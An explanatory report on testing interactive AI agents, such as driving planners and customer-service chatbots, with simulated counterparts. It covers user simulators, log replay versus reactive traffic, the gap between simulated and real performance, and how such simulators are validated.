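# Testing AI agents when the people and agents they will meet must be simulated

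## Why does testing an interactive agent require other agents?

An interactive agent is an AI system that acts among people or other AI systems, which respond to what it does. Examples include software that drives a car, a chatbot that handles returns for a shop, and a program that bargains over a price. Developers do much of their testing of these agents in simulation, where a crash or a wrongly paid refund harms nobody, and the simulation must also include the people and AI systems that the agent would interact with. The agent under test is the AI system that a test evaluates. A counterpart is any person or other AI system that the agent interacts with and that can respond to it, and a counterpart model is a program that stands in for a counterpart during the test.

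Simulated users of spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone lines, date back to the mid-1990s, according to *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2012). The motive then, as now, was that collecting conversations with real people took a lot of time and money.

### A merge and a refund

When a self-driving car joins a lane in which another car is approaching, the outcome depends on the other driver as well as on the self-driving car. If the other driver slows down, the self-driving car can safely go first. If the other driver holds speed, the same manoeuvre ends in hard braking or a crash.

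Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, studied a simplified version of this encounter. Two cars approach a Y-shaped merge where neither has right of way. The drivers can only speed up or slow down, so they negotiate who goes first through how their cars move. In earlier experiments with pairs of people, 2.83% of encounters ended in a collision. The researchers recreated the same 11 combinations of starting speeds and positions with a language model controlling both cars. OpenAI's o3 had no collisions in 110 trials and kept an average gap of 9.28 metres at the merge, compared with 3.85 metres for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept almost exactly the human gap, at 3.84 metres, but crashed in 25.45% of trials. Because the model replaced both drivers, these figures do not isolate the effect of the other driver. They do suggest that a developer's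 choice between these models as the traffic for a merging test could strongly affect the results, perhaps without the developer noticing.

The second case is a customer-service agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test in which a language model plays the customer and the agent under test can look up and change records in a shop's or an airline's database. One simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to be told both amounts. She is in debt and sad, and she writes very short messages. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the correct return, refunded to the correct card, and its messages contain both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

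The agent must get some of the information it needs from the customer, whose answers can change the result. If the simulated customer's instructions don't specify a payment method, she may choose different methods in different runs, leaving the database in different states. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote each set of instructions until only one outcome was possible. This makes results easier to score, but it also gives the simulated customer fewer ways to surprise the agent than a real customer has.

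### The quantity a test is after

Some notation makes the problem easier to state. Let π (the usual symbol for a policy) stand for the agent under test: given everything that has happened so far, π assigns a probability to each action the agent might take next. Let h do the same for the real counterparts. If the agent's action at step t is aₜ and the counterparts' is bₜ, then, leaving physics aside, the probability of a whole interaction is

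p(interaction) = p(start) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | past) × h(bₜ | past)

A scoring rule R gives each interaction a number, such as 1 for a correct refund and 0 for anything else. The expected score J(π, h) is the average of R over all possible interactions, weighted by their probabilities. Developers want to know this score because it measures how well the agent will do among the people and systems it will really meet.

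A simulated test replaces the real counterparts h with a model ĥ, so it estimates J(π, ĥ) rather than J(π, h). Repeating the test makes that estimate more precise but doesn't narrow the gap between the two values. They are certain to match if ĥ is faithful, meaning that it responds to the agent with the same probabilities as the real counterparts would in every situation the agent can bring about. They can also match by luck, when errors in ĥ cancel. For example, a simulated customer who is more patient than real ones but worse at remembering order numbers might produce the right success rate, but the match could disappear with the next version of the agent.

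The sim-to-real gap is the difference J(π, ĥ) − J(π, h). The term comes from robotics, where *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines a "performance gap" as the absolute value of this difference. Keeping the sign is useful here because overestimating an agent's performance is a different problem from underestimating it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for one agent on the 165 tasks of τ-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people playing the customer and 77.8% with the most lenient language-model customer, a gap of about 14 percentage points. With some models specially trained to imitate users, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. The 63.6% only approximates J(π, h), because the participants were recruited to play customers and had no refund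 of their own at stake.

The gap between simulated and real performance depends on the agent as well as on the counterpart model, and it can change which of two agents looks better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of real drivers yield at a certain merge, while 95% of simulated drivers do. An assertive agent that always goes first succeeds only if the other car yields, so it scores 0.95 in simulation and 0.80 on the road. A patient agent that always waits scores 0.85 in both because it loses some points for delay. The assertive agent therefore looks better in simulation even though the patient agent does better on the road.

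Researchers on dialogue systems reached much the same formulation. Pietquin and Hastie quote a 2008 paper by Jason Williams, who wrote that the goal of a user simulation is to predict how a given system will perform with a given population of real users. They add that this system may not be the one that produced the data behind the simulation. *Sim Agents*, a public competition for traffic models run by the self-driving car company Waymo, addresses a similar concern in its rules. Entrants must keep the model of the company's car separate from the model of everyone else, so that the model of everyone else could in principle be used to test new releases of the car's model. In the notation above, ĥ has to remain usable when π changes.

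Simulations can also get physics and sensing wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues list friction, flexing parts, sagging batteries and imperfect sensors, with the modelling of humans as one entry among many. In *RECAST* (2026), the same camera-based driving system got different safety results depending on how the simulator rendered the other cars. The concern here is only with errors in simulating the counterparts. These make up more of the gap between simulation and reality for a text-based service agent, which has no tyres or cameras to simulate.

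### Open and closed loops

An open-loop test scores an agent's outputs on recorded situations without letting them change what happens next. A developer might show recorded traffic to a planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed, and measure how far its proposed path is from the human driver's. Similarly, a developer could give a service agent the first six turns of an old conversation and grade its reply.

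In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change the situations it then faces. If a driving agent steers slightly wide, it has to make its next decision from that position. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts this with an open-loop test, which scores the agent in situations that an expert driver got into.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree about which agent is better. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, ran several driving systems through both, using simulated copies of 15 real intersections. In the open-loop test, VAD stayed closer to the recorded paths than UniAD, with an average error of 0.89 metres against 1.08. But in closed-loop driving, UniAD completed 47% of its routes without a collision or traffic violation, and VAD completed 35%. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), the planner Qwen-Drive scored slightly higher in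 the open-loop test after reinforcement learning than before it, but roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, in closed-loop driving.

Closing the loop around the agent does not determine how everyone else behaves. In log replay, counterparts repeat what they did in a recording, whatever the agent under test does. Yu and colleagues tested driving systems this way, letting them move freely through traffic that did not react to them. In terms of the formula, log replay is a counterpart model that always gives probability 1 to the recorded action. In a reactive simulation, counterpart models respond to the agent. In an example from *AETHER* (2026), a replayed car runs into the back of a test car that slows down, while a reactive car in the same position brakes.

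Waymo (2026) uses "open-loop simulation" for what this report calls log replay. Log replay can also be combined with reactive agents. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ranks the surrounding cars by their distance, relative speed and heading, then makes the highest-ranked ones reactive and replays the others, which saves computation.

Log replay barely works for conversation, because a replayed customer would answer questions that the new agent never asked. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same problem arises when people work with an AI system on documents and web apps, because the old session no longer determines the right reply once a new agent produces different work. Tests of conversational agents therefore rely mostly on user simulators, counterpart models that play the human user.

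### What counterparts do in a test

A counterpart can set up the situation, respond to the agent and judge the result. A customer, for example, sets up the situation by arriving with a bottle to return and judges the result by leaving satisfied or annoyed. These three jobs correspond to the terms of the formula that do not belong to the agent: p(start), h and R.

Test designers differ in how they divide the work of setting up the situation, responding to the agent, and judging it. In τ-bench, a written instruction sets up the situation, a language model responds, and a program judges the agent by comparing databases and searching the agent's messages. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), a test of AI systems for mathematics tutoring and document writing, the simulated users also rate the assistant they have been talking to. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a "Simulator"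 that supplies the world in which the driving software is tested and a separate "Critic" that evaluates how it drove. Mohammad and colleagues point out that safety assessors use models of human driving both to simulate traffic and to provide a benchmark for the automated car.

A counterpart model can do one job well and another poorly, so it helps to distinguish between them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give the example of a simulated user that sounds natural but approves broken work.

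### Where counterparts come from

A developer can get counterparts from six main sources, which differ in cost, in whether a test can be repeated under the same conditions, and in what can go wrong.

| Source | Cost | Repeatability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Low, once the data exist | Exact | No response to the agent |
| Hand-written rules | Low to run; some expert time to write | Exact, with fixed settings | Stiff, uniform behaviour |
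| Models learned from data | Large data sets, training and computing | Exact only with fixed random choices | Odd behaviour in situations unlike the data |
| Prompted language models | A fee per conversation; no training needed | Varies from run to run, and with each model update | Plausible behaviour that real people would not show |
| Real people | High | Poor | Injury on the road; bad service to customers |
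| Other deployed agents | Depends on access | Poor, since their owners change them | Real losses, including to third parties |

The standard hand-written rule in driving is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the time gap to the car ahead. Peng and colleagues object that it responds only to the vehicle in front, so they replace it with a model trained on recorded traffic. Prompted language models don't need this training. Yao and colleagues' simulated customer cost $0.23 per retail task at 2024 rates, less than the $0.38 it cost to run the agent. The variation between runs can be useful, because it lets them test whether an agent succeeds every time it gets the same request.

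Repeatability matters most when a developer wants to compare two versions of an agent. It is one reason researchers still use recordings even when they have reactive simulations available. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but log replay for testing, because reactive traffic would mix the traffic model's errors into the agent's score. Tests with real people cannot be repeated exactly. Yu and colleagues did not attempt controlled trials on real roads, because the same road users never make the same moves twice at an intersection, and staging the traffic could endanger others.

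Other deployed agents are the least familiar of the parties an agent may meet. A robotaxi may meet another company's robotaxi at a merge, and a refund agent may deal with a shopping agent that acts for the customer. Access to the other system may require its owner's consent, and the owner can change the system the day after the test.

Only real people and other deployed agents give a direct sample of h. Recordings also come from real counterparts, but those counterparts were responding to whoever was driving or answering that day, not to the agent being tested. The other three sources are all versions of ĥ. Developers rely on them heavily because of cost and safety, even though a faithful ĥ may be as hard to build as the agent itself.

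## Is a realistic counterpart really as hard to build as the agent?

The worry that simulated tests of interactive agents are circular rests on three premises:

1. A faithful counterpart model is at least as hard to build as the agent under test.
2. A simulated test predicts how the agent will do among real counterparts only if the counterpart model is faithful.
3. Checking that a counterpart model is faithful takes the same real-world evidence that would have tested the agent directly.

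If all three premises hold, simulation saves nothing, because a developer who could run a trustworthy simulated test would already have solved a problem as hard as building the agent and would already have the real-world results the test was meant to replace. Premise 1 is probably true of a counterpart model that must be accurate in every situation. But few tests need such a model, so premise 2 is too strong. Premise 3 leaves out the fact that developers can use the same evidence for more than one agent.

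### Perfect users

*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) supports premise 1 for simulated users. They write that a perfect user simulator, one that copied human behaviour in every task and context, is probably "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could build one without also building an AI system with general human abilities.

Balog and Zhai argue for the claim but do not prove it. They point out that researchers have always built agents and simulated users with the same technology: hand-written rules in the 1980s and 90s, probabilistic models in the 2000s, and now language models. They also argue that a good agent needs something like a user simulator inside it, because it has to predict what its user knows and wants. In a chess experiment they cite, human players did better with an AI partner adjusted to their level than with a stronger partner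 that was not adjusted.

The difficulty depends largely on whether the simulator must cover "every task and context". A shop testing a refund agent only needs simulated customers who can return a water bottle. An open-ended chatbot needs simulated users with a much wider range, since its real users may bring up almost anything. Balog and Zhai themselves add that a simulator does not need to be perfect to be useful.

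### Planners and simulated road users

In driving, the agent and the counterpart model have the same mathematical form. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, which set out the rules of Waymo's competition for traffic models, split the probability of the next moment of traffic into two factors:

q(next scene | past) = π(test car's next position | past) × q(everyone else's next positions | past)

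Ten times a second, the planner and each simulated road user take in a history that includes the map, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements, and each outputs its next position. Montali and colleagues note that a simulated road user could therefore run a copy of a planner.

The same kind of model can also serve as both the agent and its simulated counterpart. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how simulated traffic responds when the test car departs from a recording. The test car's paths came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step, and two of the six traffic models tested were also diffusion models.

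However, a planner and a simulated road user have different goals. Montali and colleagues list safety, comfort and progress as a planner's goals, whereas a simulator has to match the full range of human behaviour. A planner needs only one good move at each moment, but a simulated driver has to make each possible move as often as real drivers do. Always waiting at a merge may be acceptable for a planner, but it is wrong for a simulated driver if one real driver in five pushes ahead. A good safety record also doesn't make traffic realistic, since a simulation in which no cars move would have no collisions. Copies of a planner would be good stand-ins for other robotaxis that run the same planner, but poor ones for people.

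### Human limits are hard to copy

A realistic counterpart may be harder to build than the agent, mainly because developers have a different goal for each. They can train an agent to succeed, and they can often measure success. They want counterparts to fail as often as real ones do, for example by forgetting, losing patience or misunderstanding, with these failures spread across the simulated population in realistic proportions.

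Balog and Zhai describe a "superuser" effect, in which language models that play users show more knowledge than most people have and give neater answers. Developers want this from an agent but not from a simulated customer. Balog and Zhai argue that the models lack the training data to simulate changing patience, limited memory and wandering attention, even though their training text may describe these traits.

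In one session described by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a user asked an AI system for a program that draws a gunsight over a video game. When the colours stopped adapting, the real user complained that "its just like not updating". A language model playing the same user instead identified a programming mistake in a named file, and later dictated lines of code. The model's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. An agent tested with this simulated user gets debugging help that it will not get from the public.

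More capable models do not necessarily make better simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the older models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o ranked highest in that role.

### What makes a counterpart easier

A counterpart model can use information that the agent lacks. The simulated customer in τ-bench starts with a written account of her order and her wishes, while the agent has to ask her for these. The traffic models in Waymo's competition receive everyone's position, whereas a real self-driving car has to use its sensors to work out where the pedestrians are.

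Too much information can make a counterpart unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues point out that an entrant's model in the competition drives both the test car and the traffic, so it has the test car's next move in advance and can steer the traffic around the car. In their own test, the traffic model did not control the test car's path. SMART, the traffic model that won the 2024 competition, caused 0.0125 collisions with the test car per scenario when it also drove that car, and 0.1419 when it did not. Some of this increase comes from the test car's paths, which Zhang and colleagues chose so that other cars would have to react.

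A bigger advantage is that a counterpart model only needs to be right where the agent's score is sensitive to it, which is why premise 2 is too strong. In the notation of the previous section, where h stands for the real counterparts and ĥ for the model of them, the sim-to-real gap is exactly

J(π, ĥ) − J(π, h) = Σₜ E[ Σ_b (ĥ(b | past) − h(b | past)) × V(past, b) ]

The E averages over everything that could have happened in the simulation before step t. V(past, b) is the agent's average final score if the counterparts did b now and behaved like real ones afterwards. The formula multiplies each error in the counterparts' behaviour by the average final score that behaviour would lead to. If the agent would get the same score whatever the counterparts did, the error has no effect.

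In the invented merge example, too many simulated drivers yield (95% instead of 80%). This makes the assertive agent's simulated score 0.15 too high, but it doesn't affect the score of the patient agent, which waits whatever the other driver does.

Real tests also seem to be much more sensitive to some errors than to others. When *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only the language model that played the user, the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The simulated users' most common fault was giving away information too early, but the agent's pass rate was only 4 percentage points lower in conversations with this fault than in those without it. When the simulated user strayed from the assigned goal, the pass rate was 52 points lower. These figures don't measure the effect of each fault precisely, because they compare different conversations and a difficult conversation may itself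 cause the fault. Even so, a developer with limited time should probably work on keeping simulated users to their goals first.

On the telecom tasks in *UserProxyBench*, two simulated users produced the same agent score, 0.947, although the benchmark rated their quality as users at 0.737 and 0.474. An agent's score therefore cannot show whether the simulated user behaved properly. *ConvApparel* (2026), a test of simulated shoppers, calls for simulated shoppers to be indistinguishable from people at least in the respects that influence the task. This standard is more reasonable than faithfulness in every respect, but the developer has to find out which respects influence the task.

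### Resembling people and predicting results

A simulator that behaves more like real users might be expected to predict an agent's performance better. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, treat these as separate objectives. For training an agent, they want a simulator to choose the same actions as real users in the same situations. For evaluating an agent, they want it to predict the agent's performance to within a tolerance ε that the developer chooses:

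|J(π, h) − J(π, ĥ)| ≤ ε

In earlier work, Zhang and Balog required only that a simulator rank two agents in the right order. Bernard and Balog object with an example in which two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the agents correctly, but the first makes a poor agent look ready to launch. A correct ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two versions, and even a biased simulator can produce one if its bias is about the same for both, but deciding whether to launch at all depends on the score itself.

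A perfectly faithful simulator would meet both of Bernard and Balog's objectives. To test whether imperfect simulators that do better on one also do better on the other, they built five simulators, each from a different set of real dialogues, on subjects ranging from bus timetables to online shopping. They treated the users in each set in turn as the real population and had the other four simulators stand in for them. They ranked these four by similarity to the real users, using two measures, and by error in predicting the agent's success rate. The two rankings were negatively correlated in six of the ten comparisons. For one agent, the simulator that was closer to real users on both similarity measures got the success rate wrong by 80 percentage points, while a less similar one was wrong by 20.

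The study is weak evidence about real users, though. Only one of the five sets, with 25 dialogues, came with success labels, so Bernard and Balog assigned labels using a formula whose weights they call "somewhat arbitrary". A user's patience and attitude help determine whether the formula labels a dialogue successful, but they don't affect what the simulated user does. That alone would make similar behaviour a poor guide to success.

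More recent results with real users support the same conclusion. *SimulatorArena* already scored simulated users separately on how human their messages were and on how well they reproduced people's ratings of an assistant. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared its simulated user with five others on 351 real sessions. It best reproduced the ranking of nine agents based on real users' reactions, but a simulated user built on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real people. The difference in ranking is small. The correlations they report correspond to the *SimulatorArena* user putting about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, and the Claude user about 26.

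Zhang and colleagues found that traffic models that stay closer to recorded driving don't always react better to the car being tested. A model called MTR strayed from the recorded paths by an average of 2.55 metres, compared with 1.94 for another called CTG. But when the test car departed from the recording, MTR caused 0.15 collisions with it per scenario, compared with 0.62 for CTG.

### Validation needs real people

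To check a counterpart model, a developer has to compare it with real counterparts, which is itself an evaluation. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues needed about 1,000 real sessions per agent to rank their nine agents, on top of the 351 sessions they used to compare behaviour. Since real users had already ranked those nine, the simulator saves work only on new agents, provided that its accuracy carries over to them.

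In survey simulation, a related field, evidence about one group can improve predictions about another. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer survey questions as people from 12 countries. He used human answers from seven of the countries to estimate the models' error on each question, then corrected their answers for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, so Premise 3 is too pessimistic. But much of the error remained, and answering a survey involves much less back-and-forth than dealing with an agent.

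The methods for checking simulators can themselves miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users and ran four existing evaluation methods on them. Two methods detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed a simulated user instructed to go easy on one agent. The researchers' own new method detected all ten, although they designed it in response to these failures. Part of it still rewarded the fault of cutting conversations short, because their ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real people and shorter conversations made the simulated population look more realistic.

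The same simulator can also do well on one test and badly on another. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a small language model trained to play users. The model scored 65.7 on one index of simulation ability, just above Claude Opus 5 at 64.9, but came last among the six simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared.

### Shared blind spots

Many developers build both the agent and the simulated user on language models, sometimes from the same family. Suppose one model plays both roles and misreads a clause in a shop's returns policy. As the agent, it refuses a valid refund, and as the customer, it accepts the refusal and says thank you. A test would catch the mistake if it compared the shop's database with the correct outcome, but not if it relied on the customer's satisfaction.

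Researchers have studied whether models favour their own family more than whether they miss the same mistakes. *GAUGE* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judge the same agents. On a seven-point scale, the gap between Claude agents' scores and other agents' scores was 0.75 points more favourable to Claude agents under the Claude judge than under the GPT judge, but the two judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order. *Claw-Eval* (2026) replaced the Claude model that played both the user and the judge with a model from another company, and repeated every conversation for three agents. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the GPT-5.4 agent lost 13.1 points, while the other two lost 25 on average. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, the Gemini agent did slightly worse than the others. Claude Opus 4.6 came first every time. In these two tests, models sometimes favoured their own family, but this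 affected scores more than rankings.

Swapping model families cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. In Zerhoudi's survey experiment, the six models came from four families, yet 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all six. Agreement among several simulated users is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about an agent's actual success rate. About two thirds of the common variation, however, was the same in every country, so it canceled out when Zerhoudi compared countries. Similarly, a bias that affects two agents equally does not change their ranking.

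### People adapt to the agent

A faithful counterpart model responds to the agent as real people would during an interaction. But people also learn from one interaction to the next, so a model based on how they behaved before the agent's launch may be out of date soon afterwards.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). At the time, economists used past data to estimate how firms and households behaved, then used those estimates to simulate new government policies. Lucas objected that even a model that fit the past perfectly could mispredict the effects of a new policy, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect, and their expectations depend on the policy. In one of his examples, suppliers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, partly because they mistake general inflation for a better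 price for their own goods. Past data then show output rising with inflation. But if the government keeps inflation permanently higher, suppliers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

The equivalent in machine learning is performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction*. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, and they prove that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes to the model don't change the data too much. The resulting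 model is "performatively stable", meaning that no other model would do better on the data this one produces, although a different model could still do better on the data it would itself produce.

The merge example can show the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose that drivers learn how the new car behaves, and that this changes how many of them yield to it:

| Situation | Drivers who yield | Assertive agent's score | Patient agent's score |
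|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| After drivers get used to the patient agent | 60% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| After drivers get used to the assertive agent | 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Before launch, the patient agent scores higher than the assertive one in a perfectly faithful simulator, so the developer puts it on the road. Drivers learn that it always waits, and fewer of them yield. The developer updates the simulator to match and repeats the test. The patient agent now wins by more, so the developer keeps it. The simulator was faithful both times, but the developer has still chosen the worse agent, because the assertive one would have scored 0.90 once drivers had got used to it.

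Lucas thought that economists could still predict how people would respond to a policy if it followed a stable rule that people understood. By analogy, a developer has a better chance of predicting how people will adapt to an agent that behaves consistently than to one that changes with every update. Replacing the simulator with real people would not be enough to solve the problem. A road trial with a handful of cars would also favour the patient agent, because most drivers would not have encountered the new cars often enough to change how they drive.

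## What can replaying recorded behaviour show?

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the developer does not have to model how people behave. This works well while the agent under test behaves much as the recorded driver did, but it can be badly misleading once the agent does something else.

### Exact until the agent departs

If the agent drives exactly as the recorded driver did, the other cars' recorded movements are real responses to its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that a simulator can then replay the recording, because nothing is closer to real driving. One recording shows only one way the other drivers might have responded, but a large collection shows each response about as often as it happens on the road.

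Once the agent departs from the recording, the replayed cars are responding to events that didn't happen in the test. In the notation used earlier, the test needs a draw from h(b | past), where the past includes what the agent has just done, but replay supplies one from h(b | recorded past). This matters little if the other driver would have behaved the same way in both cases. An oncoming driver probably wouldn't react if the test car were 20 centimetres further left than the recorded car was, but a driver behind it would certainly react if it stopped.

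*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) compared log replay with its own traffic model, trained on 1,000 hours of driving. When the test car followed its recorded path, the replayed cars matched their recorded positions exactly after five seconds, while the trained model's cars were off by 2.99 metres on average. The researchers then put a stationary car in front of a moving one. The trained model's cars avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, and the replayed cars in none.

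### A test car that brakes early

An example with invented numbers shows how replay goes wrong. A test car and the car behind it approach a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a 12-metre gap between them. In the recording, the human driver held that speed for five seconds before braking, so the driver behind held it too. The agent under test instead starts braking gently after one second, slowing at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, and then holds its speed at 6 metres per second.

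| Time | Test car's speed | Replayed car's speed | Gap under replay | Gap if the driver behind reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 12 m | 12 m |
| 1 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 12 m | 12 m |
| 2 s | 8 m/s | 10 m/s | 11 m | 11 m |
| 3 s | 6 m/s | 10 m/s | 8 m | 9 m |
| 4 s | 6 m/s | 10 m/s | 4 m | 8 m |
| 5 s | 6 m/s | 10 m/s | 0 m (crash) | 8 m |

The last column assumes that the driver behind brakes as hard as the test car, starting one second later. Replay is exact for the first second. It is still believable at two seconds, because a real driver would need about that long to respond. After that, the replayed car does something no attentive driver would do, and at five seconds it hits a car that had sensibly slowed for a crossing. An agent that copied the recorded driver would have passed the same test.

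Crashes like this happened in *AETHER*, the driving simulator built from real recordings. In one, a planner called UniAD drove more slowly than the recorded driver had, and the replayed car behind hit it after 5.75 seconds. When the car behind could react, the same drive continued to its 12-second limit.

### How many crashes replay creates

To find out how common such crashes are, *AETHER* ran four planners through 55 recorded scenes. Each planner started each scene three times, once from the recorded state and twice with small changes to its position, heading and speed. It drove from each start twice, once among replayed cars and once among the same cars made reactive. Pedestrians repeated their recorded movements in both versions. A few runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of episodes.

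The researchers held the planner responsible for a collision unless its car was standing still or a faster vehicle had hit it from behind. Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 under replay to 9 in reactive traffic. Under replay, 98% of these were rear-end collisions. The test car had braked hard in the two seconds before the collision in only 6% of cases, so most of the gaps must have closed gradually, as in the worked case.

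Collisions that were the planner's fault rose instead, from 113 to 139. This increase of 4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10, so it could be chance. If the increase is real, one explanation is that a false rear-end crash can end an episode before the planner reaches a situation it would have handled badly. But the paper's summary states that replay under-counts the collisions planners cause, which is too strong a claim for this result.

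The four planners ranked in the same order under both kinds of traffic. This is encouraging for developers who use replay only to compare agents, but planners next to each other in the ranking performed too similarly for the experiment to detect a change in their order.

The drop from 195 to 9 also partly reflects how the reactive cars work. Each one follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model, the hand-written formula introduced earlier. Unlike a human driver, it is never distracted. The experiment is good evidence that replay creates crashes that attentive drivers would avoid, but it doesn't establish that real traffic would also produce 9. The researchers have not compared their reactive traffic with real driving.

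*Apollo World* (2026) found a similar effect in a different simulator. Making the other road users reactive raised the share of ordinary test cases without a collision from 92.32% to 98.94%, and removed 86.54% of the collisions that had occurred under replay. But in a set of cases chosen for dense interaction, the test car's collision rate ranged from 2.1% with the most conservative simulated drivers to 15.6% with the most aggressive. A developer who replaces replay with reactive traffic therefore has to decide how aggressive the simulated drivers should be.

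### Departures chosen to break replay

Zhang and colleagues studied replay's failures from the other direction. They built ReactSim-Bench to test simulated traffic rather than planners, so they needed cases in which a faithful simulation could not just repeat the recording. They made them in four steps:

1. They searched nuPlan, a large set of driving recordings, for scenes with other vehicles close to the test car.
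2. They had a trained planner propose alternative paths for the test car in each scene.
3. They used automatic rules to discard some of the paths, including those that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, were physically impossible or hardly affected other vehicles. They also discarded paths on which the test car itself drove into a stationary or slow vehicle.
4. They checked the remaining paths by hand and kept at most one per scene.

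This produced 2,636 departures from the log. In 937 of them, the test car follows roughly the recorded path but with different timing, such as by slowing down or stopping. In another 900, it shifts sideways, as in a lane change. In the other 799, it goes in a different direction, such as by taking a different turn at a junction.

When the researchers replayed the recorded traffic around these new paths, at least one vehicle collided with the test car in 83.46% of the scenes. In 98.14%, a vehicle came within half a second of hitting the test car, assuming both kept their current motion.

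These percentages do not estimate how often replay fails in ordinary testing. Zhang and colleagues looked for departures that would conflict with the recorded traffic, and a collision under replay was one of the signs they used. They also required that the other drivers could reasonably have avoided the conflict. The ReactSim-Bench figure is therefore more useful for confirming that the benchmark consists mostly of cases where replay gives the wrong answer. When the planners in *AETHER* drove freely, replay produced a collision that was not their fault in about 30% of episodes.

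### Faults that replay hides

False crashes are fairly easy to spot, because a person watching the simulation can see one car drive into the back of another for no reason. Replay can also make a bad agent look good, which is harder to notice.

Bergamini and colleagues tested a planner that had learned to drive by imitating people. Its rear-end collisions fell from 60 under replay to 2 in their reactive traffic, but its failures for passiveness rose from 32 to 124. Looking at individual cases, they found that the planner often did not set off from a junction if the cars around it were standing still. It had apparently learned to treat other cars' movement as a signal to go. In replay those cars always moved off, because they had done so in the recording, and the planner went with them. In reactive traffic the other cars might never move off first.

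The planner's fault was real, but the figure of 124 may be too high. Bergamini and colleagues had trained their simulated drivers by imitation too, and found the same fault in them. The planner may therefore have sometimes been waiting for simulated cars that should have moved first.

The same study suggests that ignoring every crash from behind would hide some of the planner's faults. Some of the 60 rear-end collisions happened because the planner was driving slightly more slowly than the recorded driver, which is harmless. Others happened because the planner failed to start at a green light and the replayed car behind set off as recorded. No real driver would have crashed into it, but failing to start is still a fault. The rule in *AETHER* would count neither kind of collision as the planner's fault. A developer who discards both needs some other measure, such as progress along the route,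 to detect a car that doesn't move.

An agent that trains on replay can also learn bad habits. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* describes how an agent can learn to wait for a gap in traffic that is certain to open because it opened in the recording, instead of learning to negotiate for space. If the developer then tests the agent under replay, the gap opens again and the agent passes the test.

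### Why developers still use replay

The main arguments for replay are that it is repeatable and that it keeps the traffic model's mistakes out of the agent's score. An engineer can rerun a failure exactly, change one line of the agent's software and see whether the failure goes away. Two companies with the same recordings can also compare results without first agreeing on a model of human driving.

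Replay is also a counterpart model, and it makes mistakes because the recorded road users can't react to the agent. These mistakes are the same in every run, but they don't affect every agent equally. If one agent imitates human drivers closely and another slows down earlier for crossings, replay will be nearly exact for the first but will keep driving cars into the back of the second. The comparison is fairer between two versions of one agent that depart from the recordings by similar amounts, or where the other road users would not have reacted anyway, for example because they are far ahead.

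A developer could therefore report each agent's score together with how far the agent strayed from the recording. *AETHER* already does this for a different problem. Its rebuilt camera images get worse as the test car moves away from the path of the car that filmed the originals. It therefore marks a moment as trusted only if the test car is within 2 or 3 metres of that path, depending on the planner, and within 10 degrees of the recorded heading. About 78% of moments qualified.

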